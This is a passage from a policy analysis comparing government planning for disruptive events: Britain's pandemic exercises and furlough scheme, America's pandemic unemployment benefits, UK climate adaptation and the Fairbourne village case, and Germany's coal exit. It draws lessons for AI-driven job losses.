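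A similar American exercise, Crimson Contagion, does not settle the question. The US health department ran it from January to August 2019, simulating a flu virus from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part. They found that nobody was sure which agency was in charge and that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment. *The New York Times* published the draft report, marked "not to be disclosed", in March 2020. But the exercise had ended only about five months before the first American Covid cases, too late for publication to have changed much, whereas Britain had more than three years between its exercise and the pandemic.

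Secrecy probably prolonged the inaction, though it did not cause it. Care home operators and opposition politicians could not object when officials paused work on social care, because they did not know about the pause. A published plan with dates would have given them grounds to complain in 2018. The plan might still have failed, since the health department had little to gain from defending the work, and American evidence on disaster spending suggests that voters seldom reward preparation they cannot see.

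The Inquiry therefore recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. For Cygnus, that would have meant a public report by January 2017 and an action plan by April, before preparations for a no-deal Brexit took staff away.

### No plan for wages

Cygnus tested the health response, but nobody seems to have run an equivalent for the economy. In June 2020 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned senior officials about this (*Oral evidence*, 2020). Tom Scholar, then the Treasury's top official, did not know how far his department had taken part in Cygnus. He said the department had no support schemes ready and had been "designing them as we have gone along". Alex Chisholm, who had run the business department in 2016, did not recall knowing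 about the exercise at the time.

In a report that July, the committee said it was "astonished" that the government had not considered in advance how to deal with the economic effects of a pandemic, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said the government had treated pandemic planning solely as a health issue and made policy "on the hoof", City AM's *Watchdog slams government for lack of pandemic economic plan* reported. The government replied that it tested its pandemic plans regularly and that this had allowed a rapid response.

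The government's assumptions were incomplete, as well as its plans. On February 14, 2020, the Treasury briefed Rishi Sunak, the new finance minister, on a worst case in which the virus infected between a quarter and half of the workforce. It estimated that the economy would be between 0.6% and 1.3% smaller than expected by 2021. Richard Wright, the lawyer leading the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) hearings on the economic response, compared this with the actual fall of 10.3% in 2020. The briefing seems to have counted the cost of illness but not the cost of closing the country to stop it. Officials had also left this cost out of the national risk assessment, and a government board admitted in 2022 that this was a significant gap.

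The Treasury's defense is that nobody had planned for closures on that scale. Russell (2025), a senior Treasury official, told the Inquiry in the *Module 9 Corporate Witness Statement of His Majesty's Treasury* that the department was ready for a general economic shock and had a "toolkit" of options for one. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser in 2020, also said that "there was no playbook" for a temporary shutdown (Lombardelli, in *Covid and the UK economy*). This defense is only partial, because closures were conceivable. Hillier remembered ministers discussing school closures in a Cabinet committee about ten years earlier. Germany also had a long-established program, Kurzarbeit, that paid part of the wages of workers whose hours had been cut, and in 2020 it only had to loosen the rules.

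### Furlough in Britain

The Budget of March 11, 2020, set money aside for the virus but included no plan to pay private-sector wages. On March 16 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told people to avoid pubs and restaurants, and many businesses lost their customers overnight. On March 20 Sunak announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, known as furlough. Employers would keep staff on the payroll even if there was no work for them, and the state would pay 80% of their usual wages, up to £2,500 a month.

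Employers could claim from April 20, a month after the announcement. Chisholm told the committee that he thought the first payments had gone out in under 30 days, which is probably a slight underestimate. That was still very fast for a program that had not existed in mid-March. Employers report wages to the tax authority each payday, so it already knew who worked where and for how much. It could check claims against records from before the scheme existed, which made it much harder to claim for invented employees.

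The self-employed waited longer, until mid-May, for their scheme to open. The tax authority learns their income from annual returns, which are filed months after the money is earned. People who had recently started a business got nothing from the scheme because they had not yet filed the required return. In October 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that as many as 2.9 million people were ineligible for either scheme.

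Furlough covered about 11.7 million jobs and cost roughly £70 billion, according to Particle's *Sunak Defends Furlough and Tax Rises*, which summarizes Sunak's evidence to the Inquiry. That is about £6,000 a job. At the scheme's height, the government was paying the wages of around a third of the workforce, according to the Institute for Government's *The Treasury during Covid*. The tax authority later estimated that about £3.5 billion, or 5% of the money, was lost to fraud and error. Ministers had intended the scheme to last a few months but extended it several times, until September 2021.

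### The $600 supplement in the United States

The United States relied mainly on unemployment insurance, which each state runs under its own rules. Before the pandemic the average benefit was less than $400 a week, well under half the average wage. In March 2020 members of Congress wanted to replace all of a typical worker's lost pay. The obvious way was to raise each person's benefit to their old wage, but the Labor Department warned that many states' computers could not do the calculation without months of reprogramming. Congress therefore added $600 to every recipient's weekly benefit, roughly the difference between the average wage and the average benefit.

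Because the supplement was a flat $600 a week, it replaced a larger share of pay for low earners. A worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a state benefit of $250 would have received $850 in total, or 170% of their old pay. Someone who had earned $1,500 and qualified for $500 would have received $1,100, or 73%. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76% of eligible workers could receive more from unemployment benefits than they had earned. Critics expected people to refuse work, but later research, including some by the same economists, found that the supplement had only a small effect on job-finding.

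Even this simple design overwhelmed the states. More than 6 million people claimed benefits in a single week at the end of March 2020, compared with a pre-pandemic record of 695,000 in 1982. Florida's website failed so often that officials handed out paper forms. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's system still used. Some people waited months for their first payment.

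Congress had also set the supplement to end on July 31 instead of linking it to the state of the economy. Unemployment was above 10% when the supplement expired, and the two parties could not agree on a replacement. The payments returned, at $300 a week, only after a law passed in late December.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the total, had been lost to fraud. Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits in several states at once, and a new program for the self-employed at first accepted applicants' word about their past work.

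| | British furlough | American unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed | Employers, for staff they kept on | Individuals, through their state |
| Records for checking claims | Wages reported each payday | Wages reported every quarter, and often nothing for the self-employed |
| Payment | 80% of usual pay, up to £2,500 a month | State benefit plus $600 a week, whatever the person had earned |
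| Official estimate of losses | About 5%, to fraud and error | 11% to 15%, to fraud alone |

The two estimates use different methods, so the exact gap means little, but the difference in records probably explains much of it. Britain had built its payroll reporting system by 2013 for ordinary tax purposes. American states had put off replacing their computers for decades, and when the pandemic came, the limits of those old systems determined how generous the policy was to each worker.

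### Improvisation as a success

The strongest evidence for improvising is that British unemployment peaked at only a little over 5%. In April 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had described a scenario in which it reached 10% that spring. Sunak told the Inquiry that furlough had prevented mass unemployment. That seems correct, although Wright pointed out that nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

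Waiting also had an advantage. A scheme written after Cygnus would have been designed for a flu pandemic, in which officials expected many workers to be sick and most businesses to stay open. It might have offered more generous sick pay and done little for the healthy staff of closed restaurants. Governments that expect to misjudge the next crisis have some reason to build general tools and decide how to use them later.

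The Treasury did have some of those tools. Russell credits part of the Treasury's speed to earlier work on leaving the EU and to studying other countries' wage schemes. Furlough was therefore less improvised than Scholar's remark implies, and its success is partly an argument for preparing.

The late start mostly hurt people whom the designers had no time to consider. The committee thought it had caused uncertainty for businesses and workers, and Hillier criticized the first version of the strategy as one-size-fits-all. Some employers had dismissed staff before the scheme was announced. Between March 16 and April 20, 2020, claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, rose by 1.5 million, and 1.1 million of those claimants were out of work. If the scheme had been ready on March 16, it could have reached some of them four days sooner, before their employers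 had to decide whether to dismiss them.

Writing rules in advance would not have removed the trade-off between paying quickly and checking carefully, which Wright described as unavoidable. But a government that has already chosen which records to use and which groups to include can pay faster for the same amount of checking. It can also find gaps in its plans before people need the payments for rent. Officials could have learned at any time before 2020 that their records for the newly self-employed were too old to support a claim.

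### What AI job losses would lack

Furlough depended on conditions that may not hold when AI displaces workers. Most importantly, everyone expected the jobs to come back. Wright explained that keeping workers attached to firms with a future should speed up the recovery, but that freezing the labor market for too long traps people in jobs the economy no longer needs. If a company has automated its bookkeeping, a furloughed bookkeeper may have no job to return to. Paying the bookkeeper's wages would provide support, which may be worthwhile, but it would also discourage them from looking for other work.

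It would also be expensive, because it would have no obvious end point. Paying £2,000 a month to each of a million displaced workers would cost £24 billion a year. Over three years that would come to £72 billion, about as much as furlough cost, while supporting a small fraction of the people. The Treasury could borrow for furlough partly because it expected tax revenue to recover when businesses reopened.

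Payroll records would also help less, because they show who has lost a job but not why, and they omit graduates whom no firm has hired. The American program for the self-employed tried to reach people without the usual work history, but it was also the part most open to false claims. To cover new graduates, a government would need other proof, such as a college record, and would have to connect its systems beforehand.

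During the pandemic, ministers could also decide easily who deserved help. They had told businesses to close, so few people objected when the state paid the wages. With AI, the employer would choose to cut the job and might profit from it. A wage subsidy could pay firms for staff they would have kept anyway, while firms determined to automate ignored it. Voters may also ask why someone displaced by software should receive more than someone whose factory moved abroad.

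For these reasons, income support that does not depend on keeping the old job suits AI job losses better than furlough does. Britain already has a way to pay it, through Universal Credit. The government raised the benefit by £20 a week in 2020, and the system handled the surge in claims, though with long online queues. But the payment is small and takes no account of previous earnings, so an accountant with a mortgage would lose far more income than under furlough.

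Sunak had nine days between the Budget and the furlough announcement. AI job losses should be easier to handle in one respect, because they will probably build up over months or years, and a government could use that time to repair its systems. But a slow crisis may never force ministers to act as the pandemic did in March 2020, and people who lose their jobs early could spend a long time on ordinary benefits before anyone decides there is an emergency.

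### Changes since 2025

Britain has now run a much larger exercise, Pegasus, which involved thousands of people from every part of the country on three days in September and October 2025. They responded in three phases, as a new enterovirus from a fictional island emerged, as officials tried to contain it and as it spread, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Ministers planned a fourth phase on recovery for the summer of 2026.

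On November 4, 2025, five days after the third exercise day, the government promised to publish the findings (Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025)). Ministers made this promise before officials had finished evaluating the exercise. They could still soften or delay the report, but they could no longer quietly withhold it. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the report would come "this winter". The health department has since set the date as winter 2026.

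That is about a year after the third exercise day, whereas the Inquiry had asked for three months. The government can argue that the exercise was not over until the recovery phase, and it did release early findings sooner, in a new strategy published on March 25, 2026, according to the Association of Directors of Public Health's notice *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* covers the period to 2030 and replaces the 2011 strategy.

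Progress on the economic side is harder to see. The Treasury has accepted that the government should assess a wider range of scenarios and consider the economic effects of both emergencies and the response to them. The Inquiry held four weeks of hearings on the economic response in late 2025, but had not yet reported on it when it published its findings on political decision-making that November.

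At least one department has written a playbook. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Draft Pandemic Response Plan* describes which teams would act at each stage of an outbreak. Within two to four weeks, a central taskforce would take over coordinating the long-term response. Once the government had imposed major restrictions, the department would expect to run grants and loans for businesses, as it did during Covid, when its grants reached 1.4 million firms. The plan also lists available support schemes, which is close to what members of parliament found missing in 2020.

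The draft assigns responsibilities, but it is presented as a guide to options and not a comprehensive plan. Every page carries a notice that the draft is not government policy and that neither ministers nor the department's top official have cleared it. Officials intended to update it in early 2026 with lessons from Pegasus. The public can read it only because the Inquiry, which has legal powers to demand documents, published it as evidence. If a journalist had asked the department for the draft, it might have refused under the exemption for developing policy that was used to withhold Cygnus.

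## Climate adaptation in Britain: a legal duty to plan in public

British ministers could keep their pandemic planning private for years, but since 2008 the law has required them to publish what harm they expect from climate change and how they intend to prepare for it. This preparation, called adaptation, includes flood defenses, new reservoirs and hospitals that stay cool in a heatwave.

### What the law requires

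The *Climate Change Act 2008* created a repeating cycle in which the independent Climate Change Committee advises ministers and later assesses their work.

| Step | Who acts | When | Latest and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on risks | The Committee | At least six months before the risk assessment is due | May 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Ministers | Within five years of the last one | 2022, next due in 2027 |
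| National Adaptation Programme | Ministers | As soon as practicable after the risk assessment | July 2023, next due in 2028 |
| Progress report | The Committee | Every second year | April 2025 |
| Reply to the progress report | Ministers | After each report | October 2025 |

Each program has to set out the government's objectives, policies and timetable for addressing the risks in the latest assessment. Ministers can postpone a risk assessment only if they publish their reasons and a new date. They also cannot hide an alarming forecast, because the Committee has to publish its advice. On AI and jobs, by contrast, the government could release five scenarios without a response, and Kanishka Narayan could announce a contingency plan without a deadline.

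The law is much less strict about what goes into the program. Ministers do not have to quantify their objectives, meet them or fund the policies. They were also reluctant to have their work assessed. The original bill gave the Committee no role in adaptation, and the government opposed adding one, according to Hodgkin and Rutter's comment for the Institute for Government, *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear*.

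### Three good plans and no good delivery

The Climate Change Committee assesses each program in its second year. Its *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) judged the 2023 program against 46 outcomes that a well-prepared country would achieve, such as buildings that do not overheat. It gave each outcome one score for the government's plans and another for what had actually happened.

| Score | Plans | Delivery |
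|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 0 |
| Partial | 15 | 6 |
| Limited | 18 | 19 |
| Insufficient | 9 | 12 |
| Unable to evaluate | 1 | 9 |

The three good plans were for railways, for major roads and for financial institutions that disclose their climate risks, but delivery was limited in all three. The Committee could not score delivery for nine outcomes because it had too little data. Seventeen years after the act, the Committee could not tell whether Britain's buildings were becoming less likely to overheat.

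Two years earlier the Committee had found fully credible plans for five of 45 outcomes and adequate delivery for none, as Water Magazine's *Striking lack of climate preparation from Government, warns Climate Change Committee* (2023) reported. Most scores had not changed by 2025. Eleven plans had improved and four, including those for reducing water use and leaks, had become worse. Delivery had improved on three outcomes, mainly because infrastructure companies had reported how a failure in one network could affect another. Those reports are evidence that the companies understand the problem better, but not that they have fixed it.

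The duty to publish has clearly produced documents and scrutiny. It is harder to say whether it has improved preparation, since nobody knows how much the government would have done without it. Nobody could draw up a similar table for AI job losses, because there is no plan to score.

### Choosing how much warming to prepare for

Drains and hospitals have to be built for a particular climate, but in 2025 the government still had no agreed figure for how much warming to prepare for. In August the minister responsible, Emma Hardy, wrote to the Committee about strengthening the government's objectives (Hardy (2025), in *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown*). The government also asked which climate scenario and date to use. Baroness Brown, who chairs the Committee's work on adaptation, replied in October that objectives should at a minimum prepare the country for warming of 2°C above preindustrial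 levels by 2050 (*CCC letter to Minister Hardy*). She added that planners should consider 4°C by 2100, which nobody can yet rule out, and that the government should set targets every five years.

This advice deals with uncertainty by giving every department the same minimum to prepare for and a worse case to keep in mind, without estimating the odds. The Government Office for Science also declined to estimate the odds of its five AI scenarios, but it left departments to decide which to take seriously.

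Ministers took nine months to adopt the 2°C minimum. Meanwhile, the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025) answered each recommendation. The Committee had asked for clear objectives during 2025, but the government promised to include measurable ones in the 2028 program. So a minister can meet the duty to reply by giving a later date.

### The 2026 assessment and the government's reaction

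On May 20, 2026, the Climate Change Committee published its advice for the next cycle. By 2050, 92% of existing homes are likely to overheat, peak river flows could be up to 45% higher, and the water supply could fall short by more than five billion liters a day, according to the Committee's *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding, and drought* (2026). The assessment covers 41 risks, of which 27 need critical or additional action (Altiorem's *A well-adapted UK*).

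The Committee also proposed solutions for the first time, with 20 objectives and 39 targets. It put the cost at around £11 billion a year, within a range of £7 billion to £22 billion (Climate Change Committee's *A Well-Adapted UK 2026* (2026)). Without more adaptation, it expects damage of £60 billion to £260 billion a year by 2050. The £11 billion would not prevent all of that. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reports that the heat and water scarcity measures could save up to £12 billion a year by the 2050s. It also reports that the public sector has tended to fund the kinds of investment that make up 36% of the total, and that private firms and households would probably pay for 41%. Nobody has settled who would pay the remaining 23%, about £2.5 billion a year.

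Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, said she would carefully consider the recommendations. In July the government adopted the 2°C minimum and announced up to £30 million for evidence, according to Defra's *Building a more resilient UK* (2026). The Met Office gets £13 million for better climate projections, and £17 million goes to a center that will study which measures work. A further £3 million will help regional authorities plan. The Committee's proposals would cost about £30 million a day.

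The government made a similar choice on AI, where its £23 million for the AI Economics Institute also pays for research. That choice is easier to defend for AI, because economists disagree about how many jobs will be lost. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on the evidence, said in its *Response to the government's new climate adaptation package* that Britain needed "significantly more funding". In September members of parliament opened an inquiry into whether the government spends enough on adaptation and who should coordinate it (Environmental Audit Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

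### Targets, ownership and money

The cycle's greatest weakness is probably its lack of measurable targets. Almost none of the indicators the Committee uses has a target, so it can say that progress is slow but seldom that the government has broken a promise. By contrast, Britain's policy on cutting emissions has an easily remembered target of net zero by 2050.

The duty also falls on Defra, the environment department, which cannot enforce it. Defra coordinates adaptation, but the health department runs the hospitals and the transport department oversees the railways. The Cabinet Office handles most other emergency planning. The Institute for Government's *The UK is forgetting the dull bit of climate change policy* (2026) argues that adaptation has been a low priority for every prime minister since 2008 and that the Treasury should take over, because it alone can force other departments to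 pay attention. Putting the Treasury in charge might also reduce spending, since the department that wants the plan would have to fund it.

Adaptation has no budget of its own, and the government does not label its spending in a way that shows the total. Ministers reply that public spending is only one of their tools, and that the Treasury now requires departments to assess how well proposed investments would withstand climate change. They have also promised more than £10.5 billion for flood and coastal defenses by 2036, or about £1 billion a year over ten years. The Committee says the whole United Kingdom needs £1.6 billion to £2.2 billion a year.

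The scores are a rough check on these explanations. Planning scored higher mainly in regulated industries and in publicly funded work such as flood defense, where someone is responsible and has money to spend. But good plans for railways and major roads did not lead to good delivery, so clear responsibility and a budget are not enough to ensure it.

Outsiders also cannot easily force the government to do more. Activists argued in court that the 2023 program breached human rights, but they lost, Carbon Brief reported. A later parliament can repeal the duty, and Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch has pledged to scrap the whole act, according to LBC.

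Blame-avoidance theory predicts that a legal duty makes bad news less politically risky to publish, and the 2026 assessment is consistent with this. The law required the Committee to publish its advice, so the Committee rather than a minister released the forecast that nearly every home would overheat. Ministers could respond by promising to consider the recommendations. This routine may also reduce the pressure to act. Ministers cannot easily deny a problem when the law makes them list the risks, but they can accept every finding and still do little about it.

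### Fairbourne

Climate policy also provides the strongest case for governments to say nothing in public. Fairbourne is a village of about 450 homes and 700 people on the coast of Gwynedd, in northwest Wales. It lies below sea level at the highest tides and could flood from the sea, a nearby river or groundwater.

Fairbourne's troubles began with a shoreline management plan, which divides a coast into stretches and sets a policy for each. These plans are separate from the act's five-year cycle. The plan for Fairbourne was to maintain the defenses until 2025, move them back in stages until 2055 and then stop maintaining them, according to MACC Hub's *Fairbourne Coastal Risk Management Learning Project*, a summary of a Welsh Government study. The planners thought it would not be viable to keep up the current level of protection indefinitely.

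In 2014 Gwynedd Council said it would not maintain Fairbourne's flood defenses forever, and Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator, identified 2054 as a possible tipping point (Hughes (2025)). ITV News' *Fairbourne residents fight UK's first climate refugees label* (2023) reports that sales fell through overnight, homes lost half their value, and journalists arrived to interview Britain's first "climate refugees", a label that residents resented. Hollingsworth Hallett reports that mortgages became difficult or impossible to get.

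It is uncertain how far prices fell. In 2020 Cambrian News' *Call for council tax breaks for doomed village* reported claims that they had dropped by a third, not a half. Homebuilding & Renovating's *Property Prices Soar in Village Despite Risk of Houses Falling* later reported a 35% rise in one year, based on figures from the property website Rightmove. Few homes change hands in a village this small, so a handful of sales can change the average a lot. Even if the 35% rise is accurate, a £100,000 house that had first lost half its value would be worth £67,500, and one that had lost a third would be worth £90,000.

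### What officials said later

In a November 2017 presentation published by APSE, an association of local councils, officials described a master plan for Fairbourne as a "planned process to decommission the village" over a long period. The help on offer included flood wardens, newsletters, counseling and a tea and cake club. A council spokesperson later said there was no "formal plan to decommission" Fairbourne, though it could be unsafe to live there after 2054 (Cambrian News' *Fairbourne*). The two statements are compatible if officials never finished the master plan, but residents could hardly be expected to see the difference.

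Residents said that by early 2023 the council was telling them that 2054 had never been a fixed date and that the commitment had never gone before the full council (Cambrian News' *Will Fairbourne be returned to the sea by 2054*). That June, officials seemed ready to drop both the date and the word "decommissioning", but they rejected a separate risk analysis endorsed by leading scientists (Cambrian News' *Authorities dismiss alternative plan for Fairbourne endorsed by leading scientists*). By September 2025, Hughes wrote about the decommissioning plans in the past tense and reported that solutions to the flood risk were under consideration.

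People lost money in 2014 because of a date that officials no longer stand by. This is the best argument for delaying public planning, because a forecast about 2054 can be wrong, and withdrawing it does not compensate someone who sold when prices were lowest.

### The planners' side and the residents' side

Planners have good reasons to speak early. The Committee on Climate Change's *Managing the coast in a changing climate* (2018) argued that acting early saves money and allows people to move in a sensitive way where defending a place will become unaffordable. It also warned against underestimating the time and money needed to help communities adapt. According to PreventionWeb, the report found that some coastal communities will probably become unviable and that nobody was confronting this with enough "urgency or openness".

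Keeping the plan secret would also have done harm, by protecting existing owners in Fairbourne at the expense of buyers. Someone who bought a house there in 2015 without knowing about the plan would have paid full price for a home that might have to be abandoned.

Residents dispute both the evidence and the way officials handled it. The village stayed dry in severe storms in February 2020 and February 2022 that flooded other parts of North Wales, and critics call the model behind the shoreline plan crude. A few dry winters are weak evidence about sea level in 2054, but they count against a model that predicted serious flooding by 2018. Residents say the council never explained where they would go or how it would house them. Hollingsworth Hallett notes that officials had no established procedure or national policy to follow, so they announced a problem that no part of government had agreed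 to solve.

### The announcement or the missing compensation

The council did not have to compensate or help the people it expected to displace, according to Saddington's *Displaced*. Residents might have had to pay £6,000 each toward demolishing their own homes, according to Smith's *Fairbourne residents may have to pay £6,000 towards the demolition* (2021).

Some of the fall in prices would have happened whenever the news came out, because a house that lasts 40 years is worth less than one that lasts indefinitely. If a house provides the same benefit every year and buyers discount the future at 3% a year, the years after 2054 account for about 31% of its value in 2014. At 5%, they account for 14%. A drop of a third is therefore close to what a calm buyer might have calculated, while a drop of half suggests that panic, the lack of mortgages or the fear of demolition bills pushed prices down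 further.

A promise to buy the homes could have prevented much of the loss. If each house were worth £150,000, an invented figure, buying all 450 in 2054 would cost £67.5 million. At 3% interest, a government could have covered that by setting aside about £21 million in 2014. Owners would still have faced losing their village, but they could have sold to buyers who knew the state would later buy the homes. Germany's payments to its coal regions rest on similar reasoning.

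The Treasury would worry about the precedent. The Committee estimates that between 5,000 and 45,000 properties could be at risk from coastal erosion by 2050, depending on how authorities manage the coast. At £150,000 each, buying them all would cost between £750 million and £6.75 billion. People might also buy threatened homes cheaply in the hope of a payout, although the government could limit payments to what each owner had paid.

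It is unclear how much of the harm in Fairbourne a buyout would have prevented, because no similar village received the same announcement along with an offer of compensation. The announcement clearly set off the losses, and sales collapsed decades before any flood. But 450 households bore those losses because they had no compensation. A guaranteed price would have shifted most of the cost to taxpayers.

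A government could do similar harm by announcing that it expected most bookkeeping jobs to disappear by 2035 and offering nothing else. Students would avoid the courses, and lenders might be wary of giving bookkeepers mortgages. An experienced bookkeeper's skills are a little like a house in Fairbourne, because their value depends partly on other people expecting them to last. Unlike a homeowner, who cannot move the house, a bookkeeper can retrain or change employers.

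A contingency plan can also avoid naming a place and a date, which did much of the damage in Fairbourne. It can promise help to anyone who loses a job once unemployment passes a certain level, without naming occupations. The risk returns if the trigger covers a single occupation, such as bookkeeping, because workers and banks would learn from the published plan that the government is worried about those jobs.

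## Germany's coal exit: a public plan for known job losses

Fairbourne's residents learned when they might have to leave but got no promise of help. In Germany, by the time the end date for coal became law in 2020, the government had promised older coal workers an income until their pensions began and the coal regions up to €40 billion. Unions and climate negotiators call this approach a just transition, in which a government that closes an industry also supports the people and places that depend on it.

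Few people worked in Germany's coal industry. Litz, Graichen and Peter (2019), in *The German Coal Commission*, counted about 32,800 direct jobs in coal mines and power stations at the end of 2018, or 0.1% of German employees. Jobs at suppliers and at local businesses where coal workers spent their wages brought the total to about 86,000. Most of the direct jobs were in lignite, a soft brown coal dug from open pits in the Rhineland in the west and in Lusatia and the Central German district in the east.

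### The commission

In 2018 coal supplied about 35% of Germany's electricity and produced almost a third of the country's carbon dioxide emissions, and Germany was going to miss its 2020 climate target. The political parties had failed to settle the future of coal themselves. During coalition talks in 2017, Angela Merkel's conservatives agreed to close 7 gigawatts of coal plants, but they withdrew the offer when negotiating with different partners, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coal exit commission*.

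In June 2018 the new government gave the problem to a Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, whose title does not mention coal. It had 28 voting members. Seven came from the coal regions, five each from business and science, four from the energy industry, three each from environmental groups and trade unions, and one from the public administration. The members included the head of the mining union, a Greenpeace director and the mayor of a coal town. Three members of parliament, all from the governing parties, took part without a vote.

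The government asked its coal commission to propose ways to create jobs in the coal regions, measures to meet the 2030 climate target for energy, and an end date for coal power. The members met in private, which protected frank discussion. They aimed for consensus but needed only a two-thirds majority. The government had promised at the start to publish their reports, according to the founding paper from the economy ministry (BMWi).

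After a final session of 21 hours, the commission approved the deal on January 26, 2019, by 27 votes to one. Clean Energy Wire's *German commission proposes coal exit by 2038* reported that the representative of Lusatian villages threatened by mine extensions voted no because the deal did not guarantee that the villages would survive. Greenpeace voted for the deal but published a dissent because it considered the 2038 exit date far too late.

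### What became law

Parliament passed a coal exit law and a law on aid for the coal regions, both dated August 8, 2020. The laws followed the commission's main recommendations.

| Promise | Terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| End date | No coal power after 2038, with reviews of whether it can end sooner | |
| Lignite regions | Grants for state and local projects, and projects run by the federal government, until 2038 | Up to €40 billion |
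| Hard coal sites and smaller lignite areas | Similar aid | About €1.1 billion |
| Lignite companies | Compensation for closing plants early | €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG |
| Older workers | An allowance from age 58, for up to five years, until the pension starts | About €5 billion |

The same law sets out the closures and the workers' allowance. The allowance also covers subsidiaries and partner firms, according to a statement by the state premiers reported in Niederlausitz aktuell. The commission had also recommended retraining and protection against dismissal for younger workers.

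Much of the protection for workers came from the late date. The average coal worker was 45, so someone of that age at the end of 2018 would be about 65 at the end of 2038. Anyone 38 or older at the end of 2018 would reach 58 before the last plant had to close. A date in the 2020s would have helped the climate more but left far more workers too young for the allowance.

These promises are not equally binding. RWE and LEAG, the main lignite companies, signed a contract with the government in February 2021 that ties compensation to closures, and ministers cannot change it without the companies' consent. The regions have only a law, although the commission wanted €2 billion a year for them written into both contracts and laws to protect it from later politics, according to Geres. The bill in the records of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, makes the money subject to each year's budget, so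 a later parliament could cut it without breaking a contract. The promise has nevertheless survived two changes of government.

### Why ministers could announce the losses

The commission let ministers use two of Weaver's blame-avoidance strategies. They "passed the buck" because an outside body proposed the exit date, and "circled the wagons" because unions, employers and environmentalists had all agreed to it. In Hood's terms, using the commission was an agency strategy, and Clean Energy Wire described it as transferring responsibility for the plan from the government to an external body. In DW's *Germany to stop using coal by 2038* (2019), Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, welcomed the proposal as someone else's work.

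The coal commission gave ministers political cover, but its members also knew things the ministers needed to know, such as which projects a mining town wanted and what terms the union would accept. Its report was only advisory, so the government still had to pass the laws and pay for them.

Sharing blame also had a drawback for the government, since members who had agreed to the deal could complain when ministers departed from it. The commission had advised against starting up coal plants that were built but not yet operating. In January 2020 eight former members accused the government of abandoning the compromise, but a new coal plant, Datteln 4, still started running that spring.

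The people who stood to lose were few, easy to identify, and represented by strong unions. They could have caused a government a lot of trouble, but their leaders could also negotiate a deal and persuade them to accept it. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, who were so numerous that each would barely notice it. Litz and colleagues estimated the full package at €69 billion to €93 billion by 2038, or 1.0% to 1.4% of the federal budget each year. The report's favorable view of the deal is not independent, because Litz had advised one of the commission's co-chairs, but its estimate still shows a substantial cost.

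Ministers also chose the date themselves. In the earlier worked example, a government had to guess how likely job losses were. For coal the probability was 1, because the government would cause the losses by closing power stations, which it could not do in secret. It could have stayed silent only by leaving coal alone, and people would have blamed it for that too. In 2018, protesters occupied the Hambach forest to stop RWE from clearing it for a mine. In a January 2019 poll of 1,285 people, 73% agreed that a quick exit was very important, according to infonews.ca's *German expert panel agrees on 2038 deadline to end coal use*.

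German ministers had already decided to act, and the commission made the announcement safer for them. So the case does not show that ministers will publish bad news whenever a commission can shield them from blame.

### The date since 2020

In October 2022 the federal government, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and RWE agreed to end lignite power in the Rhineland in 2030, eight years earlier than planned. RWE kept its €2.6 billion in compensation and ran two older units for longer during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The eastern regions kept their end date of 2038.

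The earlier date weakens the age calculation. A worker who was 45 at the end of 2018 will be about 56 when RWE stops in March 2030, two years too young for the allowance. RWE will still need people to restore the mines, but some of those workers will need another job.

In August 2026 the economy ministry missed the deadline for a review of the 2030 coal exit because it was still planning the gas plants meant to replace coal power (Tageblatt, *Wirtschaftsministerium*, 2026). Voogt (*Geplanter Ausstieg im Jahr 2030 wackelt*, 2026) reported that the delay had put the timetable in doubt. RWE kept to its 2030 plan (dpa-AFX, *RWE plant weiter Kohleausstieg 2030*, 2026). The government will decide in 2027 whether to keep three RWE units in reserve (Seyfferth, *Braunkohleausstieg 2030*, 2026).

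*Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said in September that the coal exit still stood. Reiche had sat on the commission as head of the local utilities' association. One practical benefit of appointing people from many sides is that a minister who helped write a compromise would find it awkward to abandon it.

### Where the money went

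The government has paid out the money slowly. By the end of 2024, about a quarter of the way through the program, it had assigned €24.8 billion to projects and paid out €2.2 billion, according to IWH's *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025). The paper summarizes an evaluation that two economic research institutes, IWH and RWI, are carrying out for the economy ministry. Apart from a few advanced projects, the institutes found no measurable effects yet, since large projects take years to plan and build.

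About three quarters of the project money that the institutes broke down by purpose is for transport or research, about 6% is for education, and about 8% is for business sites. The government's progress report, Bundesregierung (2025), lists railway lines and a new national center for astrophysics in Lusatia. Direct investment grants to companies became possible only in August 2024. An astrophysics center seems unlikely to help excavator drivers, though it may bring other people and firms to the region. RWI's Torsten Schmidt defends the mix because studies usually find that transport and research raise growth and employment.

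The €41 billion in regional aid is also expensive for the number of jobs, at about €480,000 for each of the 86,000 jobs that depended on coal in some way. The allowance for older workers costs about an eighth as much as the regional aid. The comparison is a little unfair to the regional aid, because a railway serves everyone in the region and lasts for decades. Litz and colleagues also describe part of the aid as compensation for failed regional policy since German reunification. East German lignite lost tens of thousands of jobs in the 1990s without any comparable plan, so eastern politicians had reason to ask for a lot.

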